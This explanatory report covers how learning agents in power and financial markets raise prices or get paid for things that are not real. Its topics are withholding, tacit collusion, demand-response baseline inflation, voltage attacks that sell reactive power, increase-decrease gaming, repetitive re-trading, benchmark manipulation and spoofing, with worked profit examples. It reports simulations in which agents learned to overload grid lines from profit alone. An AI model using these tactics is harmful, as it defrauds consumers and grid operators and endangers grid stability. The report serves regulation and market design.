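In the invented hour with four plants, buyers need 110 MW. Firm A has 80 MW at €20, and its three rivals have 40 MW each, at €30, €60 and €100. Suppose the rivals always offer at cost, while A's agent can offer 80, 60, 40 or 20 MW at €20 and keep the rest off the market.

If A offers 60 MW, the operator needs the €60 rival and the price doubles to €60. A sells less but earns €40 on each megawatt-hour instead of €10, and its profit rises from €800 to 60 × 40 = €2,400. If A offers only 20 MW, the operator needs 90 MW from the rivals and has to start the €100 plant. A then earns €80 on each megawatt-hour, but its profit is only 20 × 80 = €1,600.

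The agent starts with none of this information. It uses Q-learning with one table entry per possible offer, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on later hours. So far it has offered only 80 MW, so the entry for 80 MW is €800 and the others are zero.

| A's offer | Supplied by rivals | Price | A's profit | Entry after one try | Entry after four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 30 MW | €30 | €800 | €800 | €800 |
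| 60 MW | 50 MW | €60 | €2,400 | €240 | €825 |
| 40 MW | 70 MW | €60 | €1,600 | €160 | €550 |
| 20 MW | 90 MW | €100 | €1,600 | €160 | €550 |

In one hour out of ten, the agent experiments by picking one of the four offers at random. The first time it picks 60 MW, it earns €2,400 and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to €240. That is still below €800, so the agent goes back to offering 80 MW. A second try raises the entry to €456, a third to €650 and a fourth to €825. The entry for 60 MW is now the highest in the table, so the agent offers 60 MW whenever it isn't experimenting, and the entry climbs towards €2,400. The agent experiments with 60 MW about once every 40 hours, so the whole change takes roughly a week.

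If the agent happened to try 20 MW more often, that entry would pass €800 after seven tries, and the agent would offer 20 MW for a while. Further experiments with 60 MW would correct this, but the 60 MW entry may need as many as eleven tries to overtake the 20 MW entry. If the owner switches off experimentation before then, the agent keeps the worse offer permanently.

If A could vary its offer in finer steps, it would earn even more, €2,760, by offering 69 MW and leaving 1 MW for the €60 plant to supply. Offering the last megawatts at €90 would have the same effect as keeping them off the market.

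### When competitors punish undercutting

Firm A's agent withholds because doing so raises its profit in the same hour. If it went back to offering 80 MW, its profit would immediately fall by €1,600, whatever its rivals did later. In tacit collusion, by contrast, a firm that undercuts the others gains at first and loses only because they respond.

In an invented example, two equal generators each choose a high or a low price every hour. If both choose high, each earns €1,000. If only one chooses low, it takes most of the sales and earns €1,500, while the other earns €200. If both choose low, each earns €400. In a single hour, the low price is the better choice whatever the other generator does. But suppose both respond to any undercutting by charging the low price for two hours, then return to the high price. Undercutting now earns a generator an extra €500 in the first hour but costs it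 €600 in each of the next two, leaving it €700 worse off. This can deter undercutting only if the agents remember what happened and give weight to later profits.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked for this pattern in software. They follow the economist Joseph Harrington in reserving the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. They simulated a general market, with no power grid, in which two Q-learning agents sold competing products. Each agent chose among 15 prices in each period, knowing both prices from the period before. The agents could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

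The agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, about 850,000 on average for settings in the middle of the range. By then their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the main setting, this figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. When both agents had settled on a price of 1.78, for instance, the competitor responded by cutting its own price by about 13%. Both then raised their prices again, and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money overall. Small cuts gave the clearest evidence of punishment, because both agents then went lower than the original cut, which they wouldn't do if prices were simply drifting back to their old level.

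Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Agents without memory earned little more than the competitive profit. When they reduced the weight on future profits, γ, from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain dropped to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse list of permitted prices alone.

### High prices by mistake

Two agents can also end up with high prices without learning to punish anyone. Suppose the two generators in the example use Q-learning tables with no memory of each other's prices. Early in training they often chose low together, so each has an entry of €400 for the low price. Later they happened to choose high together for a while, and the entry for the high price approached €1,000. Either agent could now earn €1,500 by choosing low, but it can only learn this by experiment. The first try raises the entry for the low price to €510,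 the second raises it to €609, and it takes eight tries to pass €1,000. If the experiments stop sooner, both agents stay at the high price and look like a cartel from outside, because neither has learned that it could earn more by choosing low.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) analysed this trap in a simplified model in *Collusion by mistake*. Agents that never stop exploring don't learn to cooperate in the long run, while agents whose exploration fades too fast can become stuck. The researchers then simulated a market with Q-learners that remembered one period, as in the 2020 experiments. They set the final rate of random experiments at 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the agents cooperated less at higher rates.

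Two 2024 papers argue even more directly against inferring collusion from high prices. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* models two firms that have no way to collude, explicitly or tacitly, and finds that prices still repeatedly rise above the competitive level. *The Illusion of Collusion* reports that firms running separate pricing experiments with textbook methods can often arrive at prices that look collusive.

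Part of the disagreement is about what "collusion" means. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, though it acknowledges that collusion in the strict sense is narrower. But the explanations also lead to different predictions, which researchers can test.

| Explanation | Does undercutting pay at once? | What happens afterwards | Effect of more exploration in training |
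|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's market power | No | The firm has no reason to undercut, even if rivals never respond | Prices stay high |
| Tacit collusion | Yes | Competitors punish the cut, and it loses money overall | Prices can stay high |
| Learning failure | Yes | The cut keeps paying until competitors happen to adjust | Prices fall |

The learning-failure account does not easily explain how agents responded to the forced price cuts in the 2020 study. Agents stuck at a high price by accident would have no particular reason to answer a cut with a short price war and then raise prices again. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, both agents were already playing the best reply to each other in about half the runs, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%, so further exploration could have added little profit. But the same team later accepted that some high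 prices are accidental. *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023) uses the term "spurious collusion" for high prices that agents reach in markets designed to make real collusion impossible. It also examines how the rate and method of exploration affect whether real or spurious collusion appears.

A similar dispute had already arisen over electricity markets. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin let independent learning agents operate batteries using only past market prices and their own payoffs. The agents soon made decisions that looked collusive, which the researchers argued could be due to imperfect exploration.

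### Four generators on a small grid

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) went further and tested for punishment in a simulated power auction. Their grid has seven locations, each with its own price, and four generators of 35 to 42 MW each. They varied total demand (66, 85 or 96 MW) and the spread of the generators' costs, from no spread (all four at €20 per MWh) to a range of €1 to €40 per MWh. They ran each combination with and without limits on the power lines, for a total of 18 market settings.

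Each agent's bid started at the plant's real cost and rose with output, and the agent chose only how steeply it rose. A steep bid is a form of withholding, because it prices the last megawatts too high to sell. After every round, an agent saw its own sales and profit and the prices at all seven locations, but not the other agents' bids. The agents practised for 100,000 rounds in each setting, bidding at random for the first 4,000 and then experimenting less and less. The results cover the last 10,000 rounds.

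Without transmission limits, prices were only modestly above the level honest bids would have produced. With limits, they rose much further, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. The higher prices alone don't prove collusion, because a full transmission line shields a seller from competition.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three settings for closer tests, all with line limits. They looked for settings where prices were stable, bids stayed below the permitted maximum, and at least one generator could profit immediately by changing its bid. Two had low demand, one with large cost differences and one with medium differences. The third had medium demand and large cost differences.

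To test whether the generators punish deviation, the researchers made one trained generator bid for the highest immediate profit, given the others' latest bids. In the low-demand setting with large cost differences, all three competitors lowered their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and later returned to their old bids. With medium cost differences, two competitors did this and the third hardly reacted, but two were enough to reduce the deviator's profit. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the third was free-riding on the other two. At medium demand there was no clear response, and the deviator kept its gain.

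They also trained a new set of agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. If punishment were holding prices up, these agents should have bid lower, but their bids did not fall consistently. Some agents bid less steeply and others more steeply, and at medium demand the bids hardly changed.

The likely reason is that a steep bid is profitable within a single round. When a line is full, some customers depend on the generators on their side of it, just as the operator depended on Firm A in the four-plant hour. Firm A's agent also withheld supply even though it gave no weight to later hours. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou add that demand, costs and the grid never changed within a setting, so even agents without a long memory could settle on much the same bids.

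When the researchers forced a deviation on these short-sighted agents, the punishment seen earlier in both low-demand settings disappeared. They count this as support for collusion, but it is weaker support than the original punishment, because an agent with almost no memory can hardly respond to something that happened a few rounds ago. The unchanged bids are more informative, and suggest that the earlier punishment added little to the prices buyers paid.

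In the last test, the generators took turns switching to their most profitable bid against the current bids of the others. In both low-demand settings, the first to switch gained by undercutting the others, but profits generally fell below their starting level as the switching continued, which fits collusion. This pattern did not appear at medium demand. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou concluded that the two low-demand settings were consistent with tacit collusion on all three tests, and that the medium-demand setting showed only structural market power, which comes from the layout of the grid and the plants on it.

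The researchers picked the most suspicious settings out of 18, so two out of three is not an estimate of how often agents collude. The fixed conditions also made learning easier than it would be in a real market, where demand and available capacity change all day. But random demand doesn't necessarily prevent collusion. In the 2020 experiments, it reduced the profit gain from 85% to between 70% and 80%.

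The training method is a more serious concern. Each agent had a second neural network, called a critic, that judged its bids during training, and the critics could use information about the whole market. The researchers tested the agents without the critics, but the agents had learned using information that competing firms wouldn't normally share. Agents trained separately might not have found the same strategies.

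In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents without such a critic. Each of 66 generators in a model of the British grid tried to maximise its own profit. The agents trained on 329 days of demand data and were evaluated on 36 other days. In the day-ahead auction, all four learning methods ended with bids of roughly 1.5 times cost. When the researchers raised one generator's bids at a time, that generator gained nothing. If all 66 had doubled their bids relative to cost, their joint profit would have been considerably larger than it was at 1.5 times cost.

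A successful cartel would have pursued that larger profit, so market power explains the result better than collusion does. But this was not a fair test of whether agents can collude. In the day-ahead model, an agent saw a demand forecast and the state of its own plant but no past prices, so it could not have noticed or punished a rival that undercut it.

The same generators behaved differently under other market rules. In the balancing market, a generator that raised its bid tended to lose sales to competitors, and bids fell during training to between 1.04 and 1.40 times cost. Pan and colleagues also simulated payments for reserve capacity (plants kept ready in case of a fault). One generator could gain at most £0.08 million a day by raising its reserve bid alone, whereas all of them together could gain £9.05 million. The learners captured well under half of that joint gain because each could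 detect almost nothing of it from its own profit.

### From simulations to real markets

Slow learning is a common objection to the simulations. At one period an hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested newer agents that use each result to learn about nearby prices as well as the price they chose. Some pairs reached collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly pricing. Australia's electricity auction runs every five minutes, so 50,000 rounds would take less than six months. However, Frick's agents had the advantage of constant demand and costs, which no power market has.

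Punishment made the price cut unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests. In the others, cutting the price usually raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. By the strict definition those cases are not collusion, but such a small gain gives an agent little reason to lower its price. *Collusion by mistake*, by Abada and colleagues, concludes instead that more sophisticated agents may compete harder and can exploit simple ones that seem to collude. Their agents chose quantities while Frick's chose prices, and the two studies used different learning methods, so neither result settles what advanced bidding software would do in a power auction.

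The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had published a list of the stations that used it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in four measures of station behaviour, including the number of price changes per day and the speed of response to competitors. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations.

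Stations that adopt software might differ from the rest in other ways that affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from head office. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers. Assad and colleagues found the increase only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none had.

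Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this, because it should have helped a lone station too. Once every station in an area had adopted a pricing program, each was also more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment, though ordinary price matching would look much the same. They could not see which program each station used, so some competitors may have had the same supplier.

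*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) matched Australian batteries to their software suppliers. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic run two thirds of the battery capacity whose supplier is known. The study estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth later in the day and recalculated the market result as if the battery had offered more of its withheld power. In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have hurt other firms' batteries using the same software.

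The effect appeared only where one supplier's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Eschenbaum also tested 500 comparison groups of batteries with different suppliers, and none explained the bids as well as the shared software. The effect costs consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year.

This is closer to the subject than petrol, but the mechanism differs from the one in the simulations. Separate agents need memory and punishment to keep each other from undercutting. Software that bids for several owners could hold back sales for all of them without memory or punishment, and it wouldn't have to be a learning agent. Eschenbaum also found that bids from the same supplier's software moved together more closely after a July 2025 reform published more data on how much charge the batteries held. This partly supports the AEMC staff's worry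 that detailed market data can help generators keep prices high together, although the same data also helped batteries save energy for hours when power was scarce.

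## Can agents be paid for savings or services that are not real?

Agents can be paid for savings or services that are not real when the payment depends on something they can influence. Firm A withheld power to raise the price of what it still delivered. In demand response, the operator pays for savings measured against an estimated baseline, so an agent can exaggerate its savings by inflating the baseline. An agent can also create a problem on the grid and then charge the operator to fix it. People can do both without a computer, but software can make them much easier, and a learning agent may discover them on its own.

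### How Britain measures a saving

Britain's Demand Flexibility Service pays homes and businesses to change their electricity use when the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the national grid, asks for it. Households take part through a company that offers NESO their combined reduction. NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service Procurement Rules* (2026) set out how to calculate each home's baseline.

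For an event on a working day, the company finds the ten most recent qualifying working days in the previous 60 days. It calculates the baseline by averaging the home's meter readings for the same half-hour on those days. Days on which the home took part in an earlier event do not qualify, because a home that saved often would otherwise lower its own baseline. If only five to nine days qualify, the company averages all of them. If fewer than five qualify, the baseline equals the home's actual use during the event, so the measured saving is zero.

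For weekends and holidays, the company takes the four most recent qualifying days, ranks them by total consumption and averages the middle two. This limits the influence of a single unusual day.

In the service's first winter, 2022–23, the calculation also adjusted the baseline according to how much electricity the home used during a set window on the day of the event. NESO found that this adjustment often hid part of the effort people had made to save, and later versions of the service dropped it. This also meant that a home expecting an event could no longer quickly raise its baseline by running its appliances during the window.

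Businesses, unlike households, can also submit a forecast of their own consumption. NESO measures the saving against the last forecast it received before it announced what it needed. A factory can't raise its forecast after the announcement, but it can bluff beforehand by overstating it, and be paid for a saving it didn't make without having to waste any electricity. The rules require companies to prepare these forecasts to the standard of good industry practice.

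The companies do the calculations themselves. NESO's service terms require them to keep the half-hourly readings for at least 15 months so that NESO can monitor what they delivered.

### Ten evenings of extra heating

A consumer who controls past consumption also controls the baseline. In an invented example, a household normally uses 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) between seven and eight in the evening. During an event it cuts this to 1 kWh and receives £3 for each kWh saved. If it has not inflated its baseline, it earns £3.

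Now suppose the home's agent expects an event at seven and runs the heat pump harder at that hour on the ten working days before it. The home uses 3 kWh each time, and electricity costs £0.25 per kWh. The last column shows a home that puts the extra energy into a battery instead.

| | Honest home | Extra heating | Extra battery charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at seven on the ten earlier days | 2 kWh | 3 kWh | 3 kWh |
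| Baseline | 2 kWh | 3 kWh | 3 kWh |
| Use during the event | 1 kWh | 1 kWh | 1 kWh |
| Payment | £3.00 | £6.00 | £6.00 |
| Cost of raising the baseline | none | £2.50 | £0.25 |
| Payment minus that cost | £3.00 | £3.50 | £5.75 |

All three homes use the same amount during the event and each really saves 1 kWh, but NESO pays two of them for 2 kWh.

With heating alone, the household gains little from the trick. The payment doubles, but the household spends £2.50 to gain £3, and it loses the £2.50 if no event occurs. It profits on average only if an event is more than 83% likely.

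Several features of the rules make inflating the baseline more likely to pay off. Event days do not count towards the baseline, so it would still be 3 kWh if a second event came on the next working day, and the home would collect another £3 without wasting any more electricity. A weekend baseline is cheaper to raise, since four days of extra use cost only £1. Averaging the middle two days protects against one unusual Saturday but not against four inflated days in a row. A home with only five qualifying days of meter data could raise its weekday baseline for £1.25.

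An agent wouldn't necessarily learn this by trial and error. Each extra kWh costs 25 pence that evening and raises the baseline by a tenth of a kWh, which is worth 30 pence at an event that may be two weeks away. A Q-learning agent that gives no weight to later rewards would respond only to the cost. Even if it discounted rewards by only 10% a day, 30 pence ten days ahead would count as about 10 pence, so it still wouldn't run the extra heating. But an optimiser whose model contains the baseline formula and a forecast of events would calculate that the ten evenings of heating are the most profitable schedule.

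### Why a battery makes the trick cheap

A heat pump mostly wastes the extra energy, but a battery can store it for later. The home can charge an extra 1 kWh at seven and use it at ten o'clock instead of buying power then. If the price is the same at both times and the battery loses a tenth of the energy, this costs 2.5 pence an evening, or 25 pence over ten days. Raising the baseline this way pays if the chance of an event is above about 8%. An agent could keep the baseline high all winter in case there is an event, since one event in 120 working days would cover the cost.

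The home could also sell the stored energy. At an export price of 15 pence per kWh, it would get back 13.5 pence of the 25 it spent, and ten evenings would cost £1.15. Tariffs that charge more at busy times make the trick more expensive. If power cost 40 pence at seven and 25 pence at ten, ten evenings would cost £1.75, which still leaves a profit if the event takes place.

By using extra electricity to earn more for savings that are not real, the agents would worsen the shortage they are paid to relieve. If 10,000 homes did this, demand at seven would rise by 10 MW every working evening, at an hour when NESO already expects to need help.

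NESO's rules forbid this. Each company must act in good faith to ensure that nobody changes consumption on the baseline days to inflate the baseline. The standard is what the home would have used without the prospect of an event. This is close to the behavioral test of intention applied earlier to Firm A's fault notice, because it depends on whether the agent would still charge the battery at seven if doing so no longer raised the payment. Companies must also look for and report suspicious patterns across their customers, and NESO can remove a company that persistently breaks the rules.

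The test is hard to apply to a single home. A cold fortnight or a new electric car also raises evening consumption, and a battery that charges at seven may be following a bad price forecast. Some regional network companies avoid the problem by using fixed reference values for heat pumps and car chargers, which a household can't raise by using more electricity, as in SP Energy Networks' *Baselining Guidance* (2025).

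### A warning from 2026 and a case from 2007

On 8 September 2026, the UK government published the report of Lucy Yu's independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*. The report warns about baselines, according to 凤凰网's *英国拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Bloomberg's coverage. If NESO usually calls events at 7 pm, an algorithm can make heat pumps or home batteries use more electricity at that hour on the days before. The argument is that people already game electricity markets, but AI could do it quickly, continuously and at scale, so regulators who wait for the problem to appear may be too late.

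This is a warning about a possibility. The article opens by claiming that algorithms are already exploiting the market on a large scale, but it names no company, household or sum of money, and it describes the seven o'clock trick only as a method. The review's evidence is also limited. In June 2026, Yu described it as more than 80 survey responses, four roundtables and over 40 interviews, which can show what people in the industry worry about, but proof of inflated baselines would have to come from meter data.

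There is stronger evidence of people being paid for false savings than of autonomous agents being paid for them. A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, which normally generated much of its own electricity, joined a demand response programme in New England in 2007. Investigators at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees American wholesale power markets, concluded that the mill generated less while the programme was measuring its baseline and bought the difference from the grid. It then resumed normal generation and collected payments for reductions it had not made. In a 2013 settlement, the mill's owner agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million.

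When calculating baselines, the New England programme also left out days on which it had accepted a participant's offer, so the mill could keep its inflated baseline by offering a reduction every day. Britain's exclusion of event days allows the same tactic, although the 60-day limit means that an inflated day eventually drops out of the baseline.

The mill had to run a power station differently for several days to get paid. A company that manages thousands of home batteries could do the equivalent by changing their settings, and the effect on each home would be too small for any customer to notice.

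### Creating a problem and selling the remedy

Voltage on a local grid sags when many homes draw power at once. The grid operator can raise it with reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Reactive power has to come from nearby, so few sellers can provide it in any one place. Some researchers have proposed that operators buy it in local auctions.

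*Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge* (Veith, Balduin and colleagues, 2020) describes how households could exploit such an auction. They switch on their appliances at the same moment to push the voltage out of the permitted range. The operator then has to buy reactive power, and a colluding local generator sells it. The generator and the households split the profit and repeat the scheme. Veith and colleagues expected this to be hard to detect or prove, because each household only uses electricity that it paid for. They had not tested the idea, and it assumes that the operator has no equipment of its own to correct the voltage.

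Some of the same researchers later tried it in a simulated rural grid with 97 connection points. Their agent controlled when nine customers used electricity, while their total electricity needs stayed the same. Nine generators in the same part of the grid sold reactive power at prices set by a fixed formula, and the agent could not change their offers. The agent's reward was the generators' profit, minus a penalty for instructions that the customers' equipment could not carry out. The reward did not account for voltage or overloaded lines.

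The researchers trained 15 agents separately, and all of them learned the attack. The agents raised all nine loads together until the voltage fell to its lower limit and the local lines reached capacity. The full lines kept out reactive power from elsewhere, so the operator had to buy it from the agent's generators. Once the agents had used up the customers' flexibility, they let consumption drop for a while and then repeated the attack. Over twelve weeks of data that the agents had not trained on, the generators' profit more than quadrupled on average. Line overloads rose from 3 to about 2,200, and low-voltage readings rose from none to about 3,100.

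This is good evidence that an agent can discover such a scheme by learning from profit alone. It is much weaker evidence about how often a real grid would allow one. The researchers tripled all consumption so that nine customers could have a noticeable effect, and the operator's software bought reactive power at any price to keep voltage within the limits. The agents also practised on an accurate model of the grid, which a household's software supplier would not normally have. A different learning algorithm given the same task did not find such a scheme.

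That last result matters for anyone who uses learning agents to look for weaknesses before a market opens. *ANALYSE* (Wolgast, Nieße and colleagues, 2023) presents open-source software for this purpose, which joins simulations of a power grid, a reactive power market and a communications network. To search for market exploits, a researcher sets market profit as the agent's reward and studies what the agent learns. Wolgast and colleagues caution that a search which finds nothing can give a false sense of security if the simulation leaves the agent too few possible actions.

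### Selling power that the line cannot carry

Agents can also earn money from full power lines, even without synchronised households or a local monopoly. Europe's day-ahead auction sets a single price per zone and ignores most of the lines inside each zone. When the result would overload a line, the operator has to pay for more output on the side that is short of power and reduce output on the other, which is called redispatch. Hirth and Schlecht explain that many operators traditionally ordered plants to take part and reimbursed their costs, but that recent proposals would have plants compete to provide the service.

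In an invented example, the zone's price is €50 per MWh and the line from north to south is full. A northern gas plant has a cost of €60, so it should stay off, but its agent offers 10 MW at €20 and sells the power at the zone price. The full line can't carry this extra power south, so the operator has to cut northern output by 10 MW. Northern plants will pay the operator not to run because they save fuel, and competition among them sets this payment at €20 per MWh. For one hour, the gas plant receives €500, pays back €200 and keeps €300 without burning any gas. The operator buys the missing 10 MWh from a southern plant at €80. It spends €800, recovers €200 from the gas plant and passes the remaining €600 on to customers.

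This is called increase-decrease gaming. A southern plant can do the reverse by asking too high a price in the day-ahead auction, so that it doesn't sell, and then selling to the operator for €80.

Even a seller too small to move the price can do this, because the same power has two prices and the seller only has to trade at both. In *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, Hirth and Schlecht (2020) used a model to show that this strategy is possible even under perfect competition, and that it makes congestion worse. So competition between agents, the usual protection against withholding, does not remove the incentive.

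Uncertainty about whether the line will be full gives some protection, because if the wind drops and the line has room, the gas plant has to run at a cost of €60 for a price of €50. With these numbers, the strategy is profitable on average whenever the chance of a full line is above 25%, and some lines are full on most windy days.

CEER (2024), the association of European energy regulators, expects that "rational agents will eventually exploit" such openings. The game has already harmed markets, and according to the Hertie School, where Hirth teaches, past cases usually ended with a change of market design or action by a regulator. One of its examples is California, which created a two-zone market in the late 1990s and used market-based redispatch inside the zones. A learning agent could learn the game without knowing that history or where the line runs, as long as its reward added up its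 income from both markets and it had enough windy days to learn from.

### The same energy, sold again and again

Britain also has one national wholesale price and crowded lines, particularly from Scotland to England. In another invented example, a Scottish battery sells 50 MWh for £60 per MWh. The line is full, so NESO has to stop the battery from exporting. The battery's owner pays NESO £50 per MWh to be released from delivering, keeps £10 per MWh, and still has the energy, which the agent sells again for a later half-hour. NESO buys the replacement from an English gas plant at £100 per MWh. If this happens four times before the line clears, the owner has earned £2,000 and NESO has spent a net £10,000, though the battery has not delivered any energy.

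Ofgem, the British energy regulator, calls this repetitive re-trading. Its *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026) gives NESO's estimate of the cost, about £99 million in the financial year 2025/26, up from £64 million the year before. Almost all of the cost is the price of replacement power.

The estimate is rough. NESO counts it as re-trading whenever a storage plant raises its planned output within 12 hours of an order not to export and NESO has to stop it again, even if the owner had another reason for the change. The method misses resales made more than 12 hours after the order and ignores any fall in wholesale prices that the extra sales may cause.

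Pumped hydro stations, which store energy by moving water uphill, accounted for about 80% of the cost over two years, so batteries and clever software were not the main cause. The cost from batteries is growing quickly, though, from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026, and Ofgem notes that batteries generally rely on algorithms to set prices and schedules. Batteries that also hold contracts to steady the grid caused 77% of the battery cost. Those contracts require them to keep their charge within a certain range, so some may have been exporting power just to make room.

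Re-trading is legal. The owner responds to a national price that rewards exports even where the local grid has too much power, and Ofgem expects the practice to continue even if every owner follows the rules on fair bids. But it is likely to be market manipulation if the owner tells NESO to expect an export that it does not intend to make or does not have the energy for, or if it schedules an otherwise unprofitable export to worsen the congestion and benefit from the payments.

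Ofgem therefore tells owners to make sure their algorithms do not move exports into periods when NESO is likely to stop them. An agent that learns only from profit would tend to do that. Suppose the battery could export at five o'clock, when the line has room, and earn £62 per MWh. If it plans to export at six, when the line is full, it keeps £10 from the cancelled delivery and sells the same energy for £60 later in the evening, for a total of £70. After enough evenings, the agent would choose six o'clock, possibly without its owner knowing that the line is full then.

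## Can agents mislead the grid operator and other traders with false signals?

A false signal earns money when somebody responds to it and the sender can profit from the response. Power companies have misled grid operators with false statements about their plants, and one British company paid £37 million as a result. The evidence on learning agents comes mostly from simulated financial markets, where agents have found profitable ways to move prices. In several of those experiments, though, the researchers had built part of the manipulation into the agent's reward or its list of actions.

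### Moving a reference price

Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published price calculated from trades in some market. In an invented example, a trading firm holds a contract on 500 MWh that pays it the amount by which the day-ahead price exceeds €50 per MWh. Without interference, the auction price would be €50. The firm buys 20 MWh it does not need, which raises the price to €52. It then resells the power on the intraday market for €48 per MWh and loses €80. But the contract pays 500 × €2 = €1,000, so the firm is €920 better off.

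Like overstating a cost in a double auction, this scheme can work without deceiving anyone. It requires a contract much larger than the trade that moves the price. Zhang (2019) observes that this is common, because the volume of contracts tied to a benchmark is often far greater than the volume of trades used to set it.

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman) first modelled benchmark manipulation with traders that followed hand-written rules. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) also let an agent find its own strategy by deep reinforcement learning. Their simulated market had one manipulator, whose holdings outside the market gained or lost value with the benchmark, and many other traders with no such holdings. The other traders used "zero-intelligence" strategies, simple bidding rules that don't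 try to learn from other traders' orders.

The manipulator earned less from its trades but much more from its outside holdings. Gains from trading also fell for the market as a whole, but the traders were collectively better off once the manipulator's outside gain was counted. Under natural assumptions, that extra money comes from whoever holds the other side of the manipulator's outside contracts. Those people may never trade in the manipulated market, so a regulator who looked only at its participants could miss the main victims.

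The outside holdings gave the agent a motive to manipulate the market, but it had to work out how to do so itself. A power company could accidentally create the same motive by rewarding its bidding agent for the combined profit from auctions and contracts.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand. It requires a market where traders can see waiting orders, such as Europe's continuous intraday market.

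Suppose an agent has 10 MWh to sell and the best bid is €50 per MWh. It places orders to buy 200 MWh at €49. Other traders' software detects the demand, predicts a price rise and bids €53 to buy before the price goes up. The agent sells its 10 MWh at €53, cancels its buy orders and makes €30 more than it would have at €50.

The agent risks someone accepting the false orders first. If it had to buy all 200 MWh at €49 and could resell them only at €45, it would lose €800. By the earlier rule for misreports, the scheme is profitable only if this happens less than about 4% of the time. Bidding slightly below the best price reduces the risk, because sellers take the €50 bids first.

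In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman simulated a market in which some traders used the orders waiting to be filled to predict prices and others ignored them. False orders can directly mislead only the first group. Those traders could protect themselves by ignoring the orders too, but they would lose real information about supply and demand. Spoofing, like bluffing in poker, works only while most of the signals are genuine.

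Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to analyse spoofing. As Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, the agent's available actions already included the manipulative ones, so it only had to learn when they were profitable, given transaction costs, penalties and the state of the market. This analysis could help a regulator set fines, but it is weak evidence that an agent would invent spoofing. Tsaknaki and colleagues also cite a 2023 warning by Alvaro Cartea and colleagues that learning algorithms can manipulate prices without anyone intending it.

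### Starting a trend and selling into it

Some investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. A speculator can exploit these trend followers by starting a price rise. Suppose it buys 1,000 MWh of electricity futures, which are contracts for power in a later month. It pays €51 per MWh on average, and its purchases push the price from €50 to €52. Trend followers expect the rise to continue, and their purchases push the price to €56. The speculator then sells at an average of €54, because its own sales lower the price, and makes a profit of €3,000. The trend followers are left with contracts that cost them more than they are worth.

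If several speculators try this together, each is tempted to sell early, while the price is still high, and one large early sale can end the rise for all of them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, model how a few well-informed speculators might overcome this problem. They buy heavily at the same time, create a bubble and later coordinate their selling. The traders who would normally bet against a bubble are too constrained to stop it. "AI planning" here means an agent considers how its trades today will change the conditions it faces later.

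In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) reports that such agents learn to coordinate on price paths that benefit them. The slides also summarise earlier work by the same team, in which speculating algorithms learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than they would have under competition. When random price movements were small, the algorithms sustained this restraint through price triggers, in which certain price moves set off a response. When the movements were large, the restraint came from a learning bias that made the algorithms discard strategies too readily. Goldstein calls the triggers "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity". Researchers similarly distinguish tacit collusion from learning failure among generators.

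The bubble depends on trend followers, which the model assumes are present. Takanobu Mizuta made a similar assumption in a 2020 simulation that Tsaknaki and colleagues describe. In that simulation, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful strategies, found the pattern of buying up and selling out by interacting with trend followers.

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested a learning agent in a market with no explicit trend followers. In their model, every purchase raises the price and every sale lowers it, but a trade 20 times as large as another moves the price only 1.35 times as far. An agent can therefore push the price up with 20 small purchases and sell everything at once near the top. A separate cost, which grows with the square of each trade's size, makes very large trades unprofitable.

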